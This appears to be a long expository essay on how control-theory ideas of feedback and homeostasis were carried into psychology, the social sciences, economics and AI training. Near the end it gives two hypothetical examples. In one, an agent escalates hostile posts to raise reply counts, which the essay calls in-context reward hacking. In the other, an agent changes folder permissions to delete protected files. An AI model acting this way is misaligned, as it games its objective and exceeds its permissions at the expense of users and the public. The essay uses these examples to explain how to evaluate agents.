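Most psychologists who adopted control theory used it more loosely than Powers did. From the early 1980s, Charles Carver and Michael Scheier described self-regulation as a loop in which a person compares the present situation with a goal, which serves as the set point, and acts to reduce the discrepancy. They arranged goals in a hierarchy, with general goals determining more specific ones. Someone who wants to be a good friend may decide to visit a friend in hospital. To do that they have to drive there, and to drive they have to keep the car in its lane. The loop resembles the handle and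 cursor only at the bottom of this hierarchy.

Carver and Scheier also allowed loops that enlarge a discrepancy. A teenager may try to be as unlike his parents as possible, and many people try to avoid becoming a self they fear. Positive feedback alone would drive the teenager away from his parents without limit. Carver and Scheier suggested that in practice a second loop takes over, as when he starts trying to resemble his friends.

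Their account covered personality, social behaviour, therapy and health, and they argued that it fitted the known phenomena well in each field. This is a weaker achievement than Powers's, because a loop whose goal, sensed state and error are all described in words can fit almost any behaviour after the event. One can usually find a goal that the behaviour served. The word "self-regulation" spread much further than any particular model of it. Karoly's review *Mechanisms of Self-Regulation* lists about twenty terms that psychologists have used for the capacity, often interchangeably, including willpower, maturity, morality, conscientiousness and free will. A psychology paper that uses the word "self-regulation" may therefore not be describing a feedback loop.

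### Can confidence lower performance?

The looser theory did lead to one surprising prediction about self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. James Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, disagreed over it with Albert Bandura, who had made the concept famous.

Hundreds of studies had found that people with higher self-efficacy perform better, so the obvious advice to managers was to build up their employees' confidence. But most of these studies compared different people with each other. Good typists are usually more confident than bad ones, partly because they have seen themselves type well. Such a comparison doesn't show whether a given typist does better on the days when she feels more confident. She may check her work less on those days and make more mistakes.

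Control theory gives a reason to expect that higher self-efficacy can lower performance. A student who wants a B compares that goal with her own estimate of how ready she is. If her confidence rises while her knowledge stays the same, the gap looks smaller and she studies less. Powers predicted a negative relationship on these grounds in 1991, and Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) set out to confirm that self-efficacy was its cause in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*. Their subjects played Mastermind, in which the player tries to guess a hidden pattern of colours using the computer's responses to earlier guesses. They argued that a confident player decides too soon that he has considered all the clues. They could not observe this judgement directly, so they counted logical errors, which were guesses that the clues had already ruled out.

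Bandura and Locke (2003), in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, replied that the weight of the evidence was against this, and cited nine meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many others. Their main theoretical objection was that people produce discrepancies as well as reduce them. A runner who has just reached her target of 50 minutes for ten kilometres, bringing her error to zero, sets a new target of 48 minutes, creating a two-minute gap that nobody imposed on her. In Bandura and Locke's view, a theory built around reducing discrepancies explains the training that follows but not why she set the harder target.

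A control theorist can answer that goals form a hierarchy. Perhaps the runner has a higher goal, such as improving steadily, and sets the new target to meet it. Vancouver's *Response to Bandura* points out that nearly every theory of self-regulation, including Bandura's, has such a hierarchy. But one can invent a higher loop to explain any new goal, so the answer is informative only if the higher loop yields a further prediction. If the runner regulates her rate of improvement, a sudden gain from better shoes should lead her to train less hard for a while. If she trains as hard as ever and sets a still more ambitious target, she probably isn't holding that rate steady.

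Vancouver (2005), in *The depth of history and explanation as benefit and bane*, argued that the critics had misunderstood the history of control theories and credited them with properties that belong to other kinds of system. A household thermostat can't turn up its own dial, for example, but nothing in control theory forbids a system from doing so. He also thought the two sides were explaining different things. Goal-setting theory describes what people do when they have goals, while control theory is meant to explain what goes on inside them when they do it. This defence has some force, but a deeper explanation still has to predict something that the shallower one doesn't.

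Bandura renewed his criticism in *On the Functional Properties of Perceived Self-Efficacy Revisited* (2011), which contrasted his "agentic" perspective with control theory's "cybernetic model" and listed faults in the experiments. Vancouver counted 20 charges against his own papers and judged 15 of them false or mostly false and the other five true but trivial. He is not a neutral judge, but some of his answers are strong. Bandura had called Mastermind a guessing game, and Vancouver replied that players' average confidence correlated at 0.54 with their average performance, which would be very odd if the results were luck. Bandura also objected that one study never measured the "perceived discrepancy" that was supposed to explain its results. Vancouver answered that control theory requires a discrepancy but doesn't require anyone to perceive it, since much of a feedback loop's operation is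 unconscious. He is right about the theory, but this means experimenters can't simply ask people about the error signal and have to infer it from what people do.

Both sides agree that confidence helps people take on difficult goals and stay committed to them, but they disagree about how it affects effort once someone has a goal. *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (Beck and Schmidt, 2015) describes a 2008 experiment by Vancouver, More and Yoder that separated the two stages. Participants had three minutes to "nail" as many boards as they could by clicking on squares that moved randomly about a screen. Before each board, they learned its size and chose how long to give it, from zero to ten seconds. Smaller boards lowered their confidence, which made them more likely to skip the board but also led them to give it more time when they did try.

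Participants spent more time on the boards they attempted when they expected them to be harder, which fits a control loop. But they skipped boards they thought they would miss, which does not fit a simple loop, because a thermostat keeps its heater at full power even when the set point is out of reach. A model of the participants has to include a decision about which goals to adopt, which household thermostats don't make.

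Other researchers have reported mixed results within individuals. Yeo and Neal (2006), in *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, had people practise an air traffic control task repeatedly and found that a person tended to perform worse when more confident in the task. Richard, Diefendorff and Martin (2006), in *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation*, studied classroom exams and a computerised learning task. In both, good performance raised later confidence, but confidence did not raise later performance, as Bandura's theory predicts it would.

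The most useful evidence comes from Sitzmann and Yeo's (2013) meta-analysis of such studies, *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*. Within individuals, self-efficacy correlated with later performance at 0.23. But people who practise a task usually become both better at it and more confident, so the two will rise together even if neither affects the other. When Sitzmann and Yeo removed each person's linear trend over time, the correlation fell to 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation between past performance and self-efficacy fell much less, from 0.40 to 0.30. They concluded that self-efficacy is mainly a product of past performance rather than a driver of future performance.

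This result counts against the claim that confidence generally improves performance, but it doesn't confirm the control model either. The average effect was close to zero, not negative, and ranged from −0.02 to 0.33 under different conditions. A negative effect also isn't evidence of a feedback loop by itself. Yeo and Neal predicted theirs from resource allocation theory, according to which people divide limited attention and effort among their tasks. Beck and Schmidt found in a mathematics test that people cut back their effort on problems they felt confident about mainly when time was short, and that a moderate amount of effort per problem then gave the best overall score. Someone who hurries through an easy question may do slightly worse on it and better on the test as a whole, which is a sensible way of dividing limited time and effort whether or not a set point is involved.

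Bledow (2013), in *Demand-perception and self-motivation as opponent processes*, tried to resolve the dispute by proposing that the direction of change in confidence matters more than its level. In this model, a person notices that a task demands more than expected, and their confidence then rises as they motivate themselves to meet the demand. Bandura and Vancouver had both based their arguments on measurements of confidence at a single moment, which would not show this change.

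### Feedback as a message

Psychologists also use "feedback" in its everyday sense, for messages such as a manager's appraisal or a teacher's mark. Kluger and DeNisi call giving someone such a message a feedback intervention. Their 1996 meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, covered 607 measured effects and 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average performer above about 66 per cent of people who got no feedback. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi found that neither chance variation between samples nor any existing theory could explain this.

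News of failure and news of success had about the same effect on average, whereas the sign of the feedback is decisive in an engineer's loop. The two fields also use the terms differently. Teachers would call criticism of a struggling pupil negative feedback, but if it discourages him from working and his marks fall further, an engineer would call it positive feedback.

Kluger and DeNisi's own explanation still draws on control theory. It begins with a comparison between the message and a standard, much as a thermostat compares a reading with its set point. But a person has more ways to respond than a thermostat. A student who wanted 80 marks and hears that she got 60 may work harder. She may also decide that 60 is good enough, dismiss the test as unfair, or give up the subject. Any of these can remove the discrepancy, but only working harder is likely to raise her next mark. Kluger and DeNisi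 also proposed that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self, so a comment on how to fix a paragraph should usually help more than a remark about the student's talent.

The installer of a thermostat can check the sign and gain of its feedback, meaning the direction and strength of its response to a temperature reading. For a message to a person, both are unknown until someone measures how the person responds, and the same words may help one student and discourage another.

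## What the social sciences learned from adopting feedback and homeostasis

Someone who calls a family, a country or an economy self-regulating has to say which variable it regulates and what keeps that variable steady. Economists usually specified both, though sometimes wrongly, while sociologists, political scientists and family therapists often specified neither.

### Cannon's hope and Wiener's doubts

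The physiologist Walter Cannon, who coined "homeostasis", was also among the first to apply it to society. *Relations of biological and social homeostasis* (1932), the closing chapter of his book on the body, compares a country's railways, roads and merchants to the blood, which carries supplies to every cell. The body stores sugar and draws on it before a shortage does harm. Cannon thought a society could similarly store goods in good years, build up reserves to pay the unemployed, and retrain workers whose trades had disappeared. He was writing during the Depression, when goods went unsold while millions had no work.

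Cannon saw a crude kind of self-correction in politics, where conservative rule provokes radical revolt and radical rule a return to conservatism. This is weak evidence of regulation, because a pendulum also swings back and forth without a regulator. Cannon thought that societies had so far developed little homeostasis, and he treated it mainly as something to build. His proposal names a variable to regulate, the steady supply of what people need to live, but no authority yet had the information and power to regulate it as the liver and pancreas regulate blood sugar.

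Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), was much less hopeful. His friends Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to apply his methods to social problems, and he declined for two reasons. One was that runs of social statistics under constant conditions are too short. The Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, changed the steel industry so much that figures from before and after it can't be treated as one long run. Forty years of annual figures cover only about five eight-year business cycles. By comparison, Powers got 3,600 readings from a one-minute tracking run, and could start another with a new disturbance whenever he liked.

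Wiener's other reason was that social scientists, unlike astronomers, affect what they observe. A published study of the stock market, for example, may move the market. He also rejected the popular belief that free competition is a homeostatic process, and found very little effective homeostasis in large societies, though more in small, close-knit communities. In the preface to the second edition, he wrote that the role of feedback in engineering and biology was by then well established. He did not include society, although he did count the measurement of information as a subject for sociologists.

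*Norbert Wiener and the Social Sciences* (Geyer and van der Zouwen, 1994) discusses sociologists and political scientists who took inspiration from Wiener's ideas despite his doubts.

### Hempel's test

Many sociologists and anthropologists in the middle of the twentieth century were functionalists, who explained a custom by what it does for the society that has it. A rain ceremony doesn't bring rain, for example, but it does bring scattered people together. In 1959 the philosopher Carl Hempel set out the reasoning behind such explanations:

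1. The group is in proper working order.
2. It can be in proper working order only if its members feel they belong together.
3. The rain ceremony makes them feel this.
4. Therefore the group has a rain ceremony.

Even if a rain ceremony makes a group's members feel they belong together, it doesn't follow that the group must have one, because a harvest feast or a ball game might have the same effect. At most, the group must have something with that effect. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins rejected the idea that a thing is present in a system because of its effects on that system, which he found at the core of almost every recent account of functions. The idea is true of a thermostat, which is on the wall because somebody put it there to keep the temperature steady. To apply it to a rain ceremony, somebody would have to show how the ceremony's effect on the group caused people to start it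 or keep it going.

Another problem is the phrase "adequate, or effective, or proper, working order", which Martin (2012) quotes from Hempel in *Die Macht der Funktionen*. Martin remarks that it is so abstract that it fits capacitors, memorial speeches and pay negotiations. If any surviving group counts as working properly, the claim that its customs keep it working is true whatever the group does.

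Hempel showed how to turn such a statement into a claim that observations could refute. Anyone who calls a society self-regulating should state which condition it maintains, within what range, and by what process. The claim about the heated room easily meets this requirement. The thermostat varies the heat to keep the temperature at its sensor within about three degrees of the set point, on any night that would leave the unheated room between −5 and 20°C. For the rain ceremony, the claim might be that members meet at least twice a year, and that the elders arrange another gathering whenever a ceremony lapses. If a government bans the ceremony and nobody arranges another gathering, the claim is false.

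Functional language can still be useful when it is used more loosely. *What Functions Explain* (2000) describes functional analysis as uncontroversial when it only guides research, as when a biologist finds mitochondria in a cell and asks what they do there. Similarly, a sociologist may ask what keeps a town's crime rate steady, but calling the town self-regulating only restates the question.

The political scientist David Easton came closer than most to meeting Hempel's standard, in books he published in 1965. In his model, people make demands, such as for a road or a tax cut, and give support by voting and obeying the law. Officials turn these inputs into decisions, and feedback occurs when the decisions affect what people demand and support next. Easton also named two essential variables that the system must maintain. Officials must be able to make decisions for the whole society, and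 most people must accept most of those decisions as binding. Ashby had used the term "essential variables" for the quantities an organism must keep within limits to survive.

Easton stated a condition and sketched a process, but he gave no figure for the range. Suppose the share of people who pay their taxes falls from 95 to 80 per cent and recovers to 90 after a reform. Without a figure, we can't tell whether 80 per cent was within the range, in which case the essential variable was never in danger, or outside it, in which case the regulation had already failed. Easton also allowed a political system to persist by changing, even drastically. By that standard, the system persists when a country goes from monarchy to republic to dictatorship, as long as somebody makes decisions and most people obey them. Almost nothing short of complete collapse would count against the model, and it can't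 predict which governments will fall.

Narrower claims about politics are easier to test. For example, a government might release grain from its stores whenever the price of bread rises above a set threshold. A historian could look up the threshold, the prices and the releases, and check whether bad harvests moved bread prices less than they had before the policy began. Such a policy would be ordinary regulation, close to what Cannon had hoped for.

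### Families that seemed to want an illness

In 1957 the psychiatrist Don Jackson published a paper on what he called family homeostasis. He worked in Palo Alto, California, with Bateson, who had brought back ideas from the Macy conferences. Jackson had noticed that when a psychiatric patient got better, somebody else in the family sometimes got worse, or the family disrupted the treatment. He suggested that families, like bodies, act to keep certain conditions constant, and that the patient's illness may help keep the family steady. This was useful because it encouraged therapists to see the whole family when treating one member.

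In a hypothetical family, the parents stop quarrelling to look after their daughter when she becomes ill. When she recovers, the quarrels start again, and she falls ill once more. A therapist who followed Jackson might say that her illness keeps the parents' conflict within limits. This claim names a variable, the amount of conflict, and a process. If the story is accurate, there is a negative feedback loop, since more conflict leads to illness and illness leads to less conflict. But nobody has to want the daughter to be ill. The parents quarrel because they disagree, she falls ill under the strain, and they stop because they are worried about her.

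Therapists often took the extra step of saying that the family needed the illness. In his 1982 paper "Beyond Homeostasis", the family therapist Paul Dell objected that the term "homeostasis" turned a description of families that stay the same into a cause of their staying the same. It also implied that the family, or some part of it, was working to prevent change, as if it had a will. A therapist who believed this could interpret a mother's doubts about the treatment as the family's resistance, and therefore as evidence for the treatment. Richard Taylor had complained in 1950 that people read human purposes into torpedoes. Family therapists who used the borrowed term similarly read into a family a purpose that its members might not have and would be ashamed of.

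Dell preferred the word "coherence" to "homeostasis" for the way the behaviour of a family's members fits together. "Coherence" doesn't suggest a hidden purpose, just as saying that a marble rests at the bottom of a bowl doesn't suggest that anything is steering it. But any family that exists fits together somehow, so "coherence" does no better than "homeostasis" on Hempel's test.

Clinical anecdotes could not settle whether families regulate anything, because therapists remember the cases in which a patient recovered and a brother broke down. Suppose that in 15 of 100 families whose patient recovers, another member falls ill within a year. That would support homeostasis only if the rate were lower in families whose patient does not recover. The daughter's case would need a test like Powers's with the strip of cardboard. If her illness works by worrying her parents, it should have no effect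 on their quarrels while she lives abroad and they don't know she is ill.

In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, Bechtel and Bich (2024) argue that the cyberneticists overshadowed a broader idea of homeostasis, which Cannon had developed from the work of the French physiologist Claude Bernard. Bernard studied what allows an organism to live a free and independent life. For example, a mammal with a steady body temperature can hunt on a cold morning when a lizard can't. Family therapists used "homeostasis" to mean nearly the opposite, a family's inability to do anything new.

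### Phillips and the delayed correction

Economists had an easier start, because governments already published figures for production, prices and unemployment. A. W. Phillips had also trained as an engineer before he became an economist. In 1949 he built a machine in which coloured water flowing between tanks represented money flowing through an economy. In a 1954 paper he treated a government's attempts to stabilise production as a feedback loop and asked how the government should respond when production falls below a target.

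Phillips compared three policies, in which the government raises its spending in proportion to the present shortfall, the accumulated shortfall, or the speed at which the shortfall is changing. Engineers call these proportional, integral and derivative control. As in the heated room, proportional control leaves part of the shortfall in place and integral control can set off cycles. Derivative control damps such swings because it opposes rapid change, as American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* explains.

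Delay makes the cycles worse, and governments act late. Suppose a lasting fall in demand leaves production 10 units below target. Each quarter, the government changes its spending by half of the gap it sees, and one unit of spending adds one unit of production. If the figures are one quarter old, the gap halves every quarter. If reporting the gap and getting the spending to take effect together take a year, production stays 10 units low for that year and returns to target one quarter later, but the corrections for last year's shortfall keep arriving. Production rises to 12.5 above target after two years, falls to 15 below it in the fourth year and reaches almost 18 above it in the sixth. The economy would have been steadier with no policy. If the government responds to a quarter of the gap instead of half, with the same delay, production overshoots by less than 4 and then settles.

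Phillips's conclusion that corrective policy can itself cause oscillation depends on quantities that economists can try to measure, such as the length of the delay and the effect of spending. Critics could therefore dispute his values or his equations, which they could not do with family homeostasis. The most important critics instead pointed out that an economy consists of people who know that the government is trying to control it.

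### When the plant reads the newspaper

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the statistical relationships in economic models change when policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) concluded that optimal control theory is the wrong tool for economic planning. They had set out to show that it could work even if people have rational expectations, meaning that people make the best forecasts they can from what they know about how the government decides. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims helped change Kydland and Prescott's minds.

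A flood plain illustrates the problem. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is best for the government to protect them with dams. A government that always does what is best in the present situation will therefore build the dams. People know this, so they build the houses. The government would get a better result if it could commit in advance to never protecting the houses, or if it banned building there. Kydland and Prescott write that planning is "not a game against nature but, rather, a game against rational economic agents."

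Their main example concerns inflation and unemployment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, has a version that is easy to calculate. Unemployment is

u = u* − α(π − πᵉ)

where u* is its normal rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and α measures how strongly unemployment responds. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. The government wants unemployment below its normal rate and inflation at zero. It tries to minimise

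½(u − ku*)² + ½γπ²

where ku* is its target for unemployment and γ is the weight it gives to inflation.

Suppose normal unemployment is 6 per cent, the target is 4 per cent, α is 1 and γ is 0.5. The government chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, and its best choice is (2 + πᵉ) / 1.5. The table shows the inflation it chooses for four possible levels of expected inflation, in per cent.

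| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Resulting unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 6.67 |

If people expect no inflation, the government does best to create some. But people who understand the government will not expect zero or 2 per cent, because they can work out that it would then choose more. Only an expectation of 4 per cent comes true. Unemployment is then still 6 per cent, so the government has gained nothing from its freedom to choose. Its penalty is 6 by the formula above. If it could have bound itself to zero inflation, unemployment would also have been 6 per cent, and the penalty would have been only 2.

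Better equations or planning further ahead would not help this government, because it already knows exactly how the economy works. Kydland and Prescott accept that control theory would be the right tool if expectations followed past prices mechanically, since expectations would then be part of the system's state, like the temperature of the walls in a heated room. But a change of administration can alter what people expect before any price has moved. The argument holds even if people can only partly predict what the government will do.

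The paper also reports simulations of a tax credit for business investment. A policymaker estimates how firms invest, uses control theory to find the best policy and puts it into effect. Firms adjust, the estimates turn out to be wrong, and the policymaker calculates again. In most cases this process settled on a policy, but Kydland and Prescott could always find another feedback rule that did better. In one example performance improved for two rounds and then declined, and the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the tax credit alone. In another the process never settled, and the economy's swings grew with every round.

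These results show that such a failure is possible but not that it is common. The authors say that their models are far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations, and they themselves chose two of the economic parameters and the weights on the policymaker's aims. The simulations also don't count against feedback in general, since the better rules were feedback rules too. Policy failed when the policymaker recalculated the best policy at every stage as if firms would not react to the recalculation.

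### What economists did next

Economists responded by treating policy as a game. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states the lesson more mildly than the 1977 paper, saying that control theory alone is not enough to analyse optimal policy. In a repeated game, a government that keeps inflation low this year may earn a reputation that lowers the inflation people expect next year, so it has a reason not to surprise them with higher inflation. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government should hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a banker whose γ is 2 instead of 0.5 would produce inflation of 1 per cent, with unemployment still at 6 per cent. By the public's formula, the penalty falls from 6 to 2.25. However, such a banker does less to protect jobs when an unexpected shock hits the economy.

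New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks in the 1990s. In 2004 the Academy thought such reforms had arguably been an important factor in the low inflation of the preceding years. Independent central banks did not prevent the surge in prices of 2021 and 2022, but that is not strong evidence against the theory, which is about the inflation people come to expect in normal times.

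The idea of feedback also survived in central banking. In 1993 the economist John Taylor described a rule by which a central bank raises its interest rate by one and a half points for each extra point of inflation. The size of the response matters because too small a rate increase can create positive feedback. If inflation rises by one point and the interest rate by only half a point, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, people spend more and inflation rises further.

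Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought in robust control to deal with a different weakness, the risk that the policymaker's model is wrong. Their policymaker doesn't trust any single model of the economy and looks for a policy that does tolerably well under every model close to the preferred one, as if an opponent would choose the worst of them. This protects against errors of limited size in the equations, but it can't by itself make a promise of low inflation believable. For that, economists still rely on reputation and institutions, which were not in Phillips's equations.

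### Two traditions, one vocabulary

George Richardson's 1991 history of feedback thought in the social sciences helps explain why Phillips and Jackson could use the same terms so differently. Richardson distinguishes a servomechanisms tradition from a cybernetic one. Phillips belongs to the first, as does Jay Forrester, who modelled the swings in firms' orders and stocks. People in this tradition write equations for a whole system and study how its positive and negative loops produce growth, cycles or stability over time. Writers in the cybernetic tradition, such as Bateson, think of feedback mainly as messages that correct a course. They focus mostly on negative feedback and homeostasis, and seldom calculate how the system will behave.

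Bateson and Jackson were less rigorous than Phillips partly because they were asking how members of a family make sense of each other's behaviour, for which nobody had a unit of measurement. A writer who borrows a term from one tradition and an argument from the other can go wrong. For example, Phillips proved that a delayed correction causes cycles in his equations. His proof does not support the claim that a family's quarrels come in cycles for the same reason, unless somebody has measured the delay and the strength of the response.

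The historian and sociologist of science Geoffrey Bowker offered another explanation of how the vocabulary spread so far. In a 1993 paper on how cyberneticians claimed to have a universal science, he described one of their strategies as legitimacy exchange. Someone making a bold claim in one field cited another field for support, and people making equally bold claims in that field did the same in return. A physiologist could say that engineers had shown how feedback works, an engineer could say that physiologists had found it throughout the body, and a family therapist could cite both. The common vocabulary made this possible because the same word seemed to name the same discovery each time.

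Cybernetics later lost most of this standing. Stichweh notes in *Automaten* that an encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences published in 2001 has no article on Wiener or cybernetics in its 16,695 pages, although it has one on "sociocybernetics", limited to work after 1970. Neither this decline nor the previous success proves whether the earlier claims were true. Bowker's account explains how a claim can gain support without new evidence, but each claim still has to be checked in its own field, because evidence that the pancreas regulates blood sugar, for example, is not evidence about families.

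## Whether “feedback” names the same thing in AI training, use and society

Writers on AI use "feedback" for a rater's judgement of an answer, an error message that an agent reads, the repayments a bank uses to retrain its credit model, and the help that AI systems give in building their successors. Something comes back in each case, but it goes to different places, and the delay ranges from under a second to years. In the heated room, the temperature comes back to the thermostat within minutes and changes how much heat the heater supplies. Each use of the word in AI needs an equally definite account of what comes back, where it goes, how long it takes and what it changes.

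### RLHF and the heated room

Nosrati and colleagues write that RLHF "acts as a control loop". They treat the language model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. The table extends the comparison to the other parts of the heated room.

| Part of the loop | Heated room | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room and its heater | The language model |
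| Sensed value | The temperature | A score for each answer |
| Sensor | The thermometer | Human raters, then a reward model that predicts their ratings |
| Controller | The thermostat | The algorithm that updates the weights |
| Set point | 20°C | None: a higher score is always better |
| Disturbance | A cold night | None in particular: the aim is to change the model, not to hold it steady |

The top half of the table fits the control-theory meaning of feedback well. During reinforcement learning, each round of scores changes the weights, and the adjusted model produces the next answers. This is a closed loop because the model's outputs affect its later outputs, with a delay of seconds or minutes.

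The human raters may not be part of the feedback loop, though. Suppose raters compare 50,000 pairs of answers in March, the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, and the language model then trains against the reward model for two weeks in April. Nobody rates the April answers. This is like measuring a room's temperature for a week, working out a formula that predicts it from the heater's settings, and then removing the thermometer. The formula would stay accurate until conditions differed from those of that week. If the developers instead collect ratings of the newest answers and refit the reward model, human judgement does feed back into the language model, with a delay of days or weeks.

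The same ratings can train a model without this loop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the stored comparisons, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that researchers devised DPO partly to replace the RLHF loop with something closer to ordinary supervised training. Two developers could therefore use identical "human feedback" while only one of them has a loop between the model's outputs and its updates.

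The missing set point is a larger difference. There is no score at which the algorithm has reached its goal and stops pushing. What restrains it is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The best balance between the two gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a blunt answer 80 per cent of the time and a flattering one 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the flattering answer's share rises to 40 per cent, with λ = 0.5 to 65 per cent, and with λ = 0.1 to almost 100 per cent. Nobody chose 40 per cent as a value to hold. The model ends up there because two pressures balance, much as the marble in the bowl settles a little off centre in a steady breeze.

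Developers can add a real set point to this stage. They choose a target for the distance between the model and its reference, and a program raises λ when the distance is too large and lowers it when the distance is too small. For instance, a distance 20 per cent above the target might raise λ by 2 per cent. OpenAI researchers used a controller of this kind in an early version of RLHF in 2019. It works like a thermostat, but it regulates the distance between two models, not the quality of the answers.

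*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) instead treats the update algorithm itself as a feedback loop with three signals: the reward, the distance from the reference model, and the importance ratio, which compares how likely an action is under the current model and under the version that took it. None of these signals comes directly from a person. Two researchers may therefore both call RLHF a feedback loop but mean different loops. Neither loop operates once training ends and the weights stay fixed.

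### Control, behavioural and exo-feedback

A finished model can take part in other loops. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), written for policymakers who deal with reinforcement learning systems, distinguishes such loops by sorting feedback into three kinds according to what it changes. Its running examples are a thermostat and an app that chooses the next video to play.

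| Kind | What it changes | Thermostat | Video app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control feedback | The next action, while the rule for choosing actions stays the same | A low reading switches on the furnace | The viewing history determines the next video |
| Behavioural feedback | The rule itself | A smart thermostat learns how quickly to turn on the furnace | The app learns which choices keep people watching |
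| Exo-feedback | The surroundings in which the rule operates | Households change their idea of a comfortable home | Video makers turn to outrage to attract attention |

An ordinary thermostat has only control feedback, which may act many times a second. An engineer wrote its rule, and cold weather doesn't change it. RLHF is behavioural feedback because it changes the model's weights. An agent that reads an error message and tries something else is using control feedback, since its weights stay the same. If website owners rewrite their pages to influence agents, and agents then read those pages, that is exo-feedback, which may take months or years to appear.

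The distinction also matters for responsibility. Gilbert and colleagues describe someone who starts watching violent extremist videos and whose app then learns to offer little else. If the app used only control feedback, the engineer who wrote the rule could be held responsible for the recommendations. Responsibility is harder to assign with behavioural feedback, because the rule came partly from the viewer's own choices.

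Exo-feedback is the loosest of the three categories. In one of the white paper's examples, smart thermostats may change the load on a town's electricity grid. Engineers would call this a side effect if it never affects what the thermostats sense or do. It becomes feedback if, for example, the electricity company raises evening prices in response and the thermostats take prices into account.

The term "control feedback" can also fit poorly. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same scheme to dialogue agents and identifies control feedback with the language model itself. The model's earlier tokens become part of its input, which forms a loop, but the loop has no equivalent of a thermostat's temperature reading. Nothing in it indicates that a sentence the model has written is false.

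### An agent that reads the results of its own posts

An agent with tools gets information from outside. Suppose a company tells an agent to increase the number of replies to its social media posts, and gives the agent access to earlier posts and their reply counts. A mild post gets 40 replies and a sharper one gets 90. The agent reads both figures and writes an even sharper post, which gets 150, though nobody asked it to be hostile. The public's response enters the agent's context within hours and changes the next post, without changing the agent's weights.

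In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues called this kind of failure "in-context reward hacking", in which a model in use pursues an objective through such a loop and causes harmful side effects. Tests that use a fixed list of prompts can miss it, because the harm appears only after the model's actions have changed what it reads. To catch it, an evaluator has to let the loop run for several rounds.

The evaluator should also run the agent with the loop cut, by giving it reply counts in random order. If its posts grow just as hostile, the cause is something other than the public's response, perhaps that the model tends to exaggerate whatever style it finds in its context. If the hostility grows only with the true counts, the public's response is driving it.

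Error messages can produce a similar result. An agent told to delete old files may read that it lacks permission for one folder, and respond by changing the permissions. This loop works as control, because the agent senses that files remain and acts until they are gone. But the loop contains no signal for whether protected files were left alone, which the user also cared about. The lamp beside the thermostat caused the same sort of failure when it kept the sensor at 20°C while the occupant was cold.

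### Predictions that change the data

Society becomes part of the feedback loop when people act on a model's predictions and developers then retrain the model on what those people did. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described this problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and their framework is one of the few in AI that clearly define a loop gain.

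Suppose 8 per cent of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate. The bank raises interest rates when it predicts more defaults, and each percentage point in the prediction adds 0.2 of a point to the true default rate. In its first year the bank charges everybody the lowest interest rate, sees 8 per cent default, and trains its model to predict 8. When it sets interest rates using that prediction, the default rate rises to 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 per cent. The bank retrains its model to predict 9.6, and the default rate rises to 9.92, then to 9.98 the following year. The default rate approaches 10 per cent. A model that predicts 10 per cent would be correct every year, so retraining would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

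The loop gain is 0.2, and the end point is 8 / (1 − 0.2) = 10, by the same formula that gave the effect of positive feedback on a push. In the general case, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The bank uses squared error as its loss, so β and γ are equal and the factor is 0.2. The remaining distance of 2 points therefore shrinks to 0.4 and then to 0.08.

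The same condition applies to self-defeating predictions. If the bank sent borrowers to a debt adviser instead of charging them more, and each predicted point lowered the default rate by half a point, successive predictions would be 8, 4, 6 and 5, settling at about 5.3. Such swings need not settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 otherwise, so repeated retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A traffic app might behave like this if every driver avoided a road when the app predicted a jam and used it otherwise.

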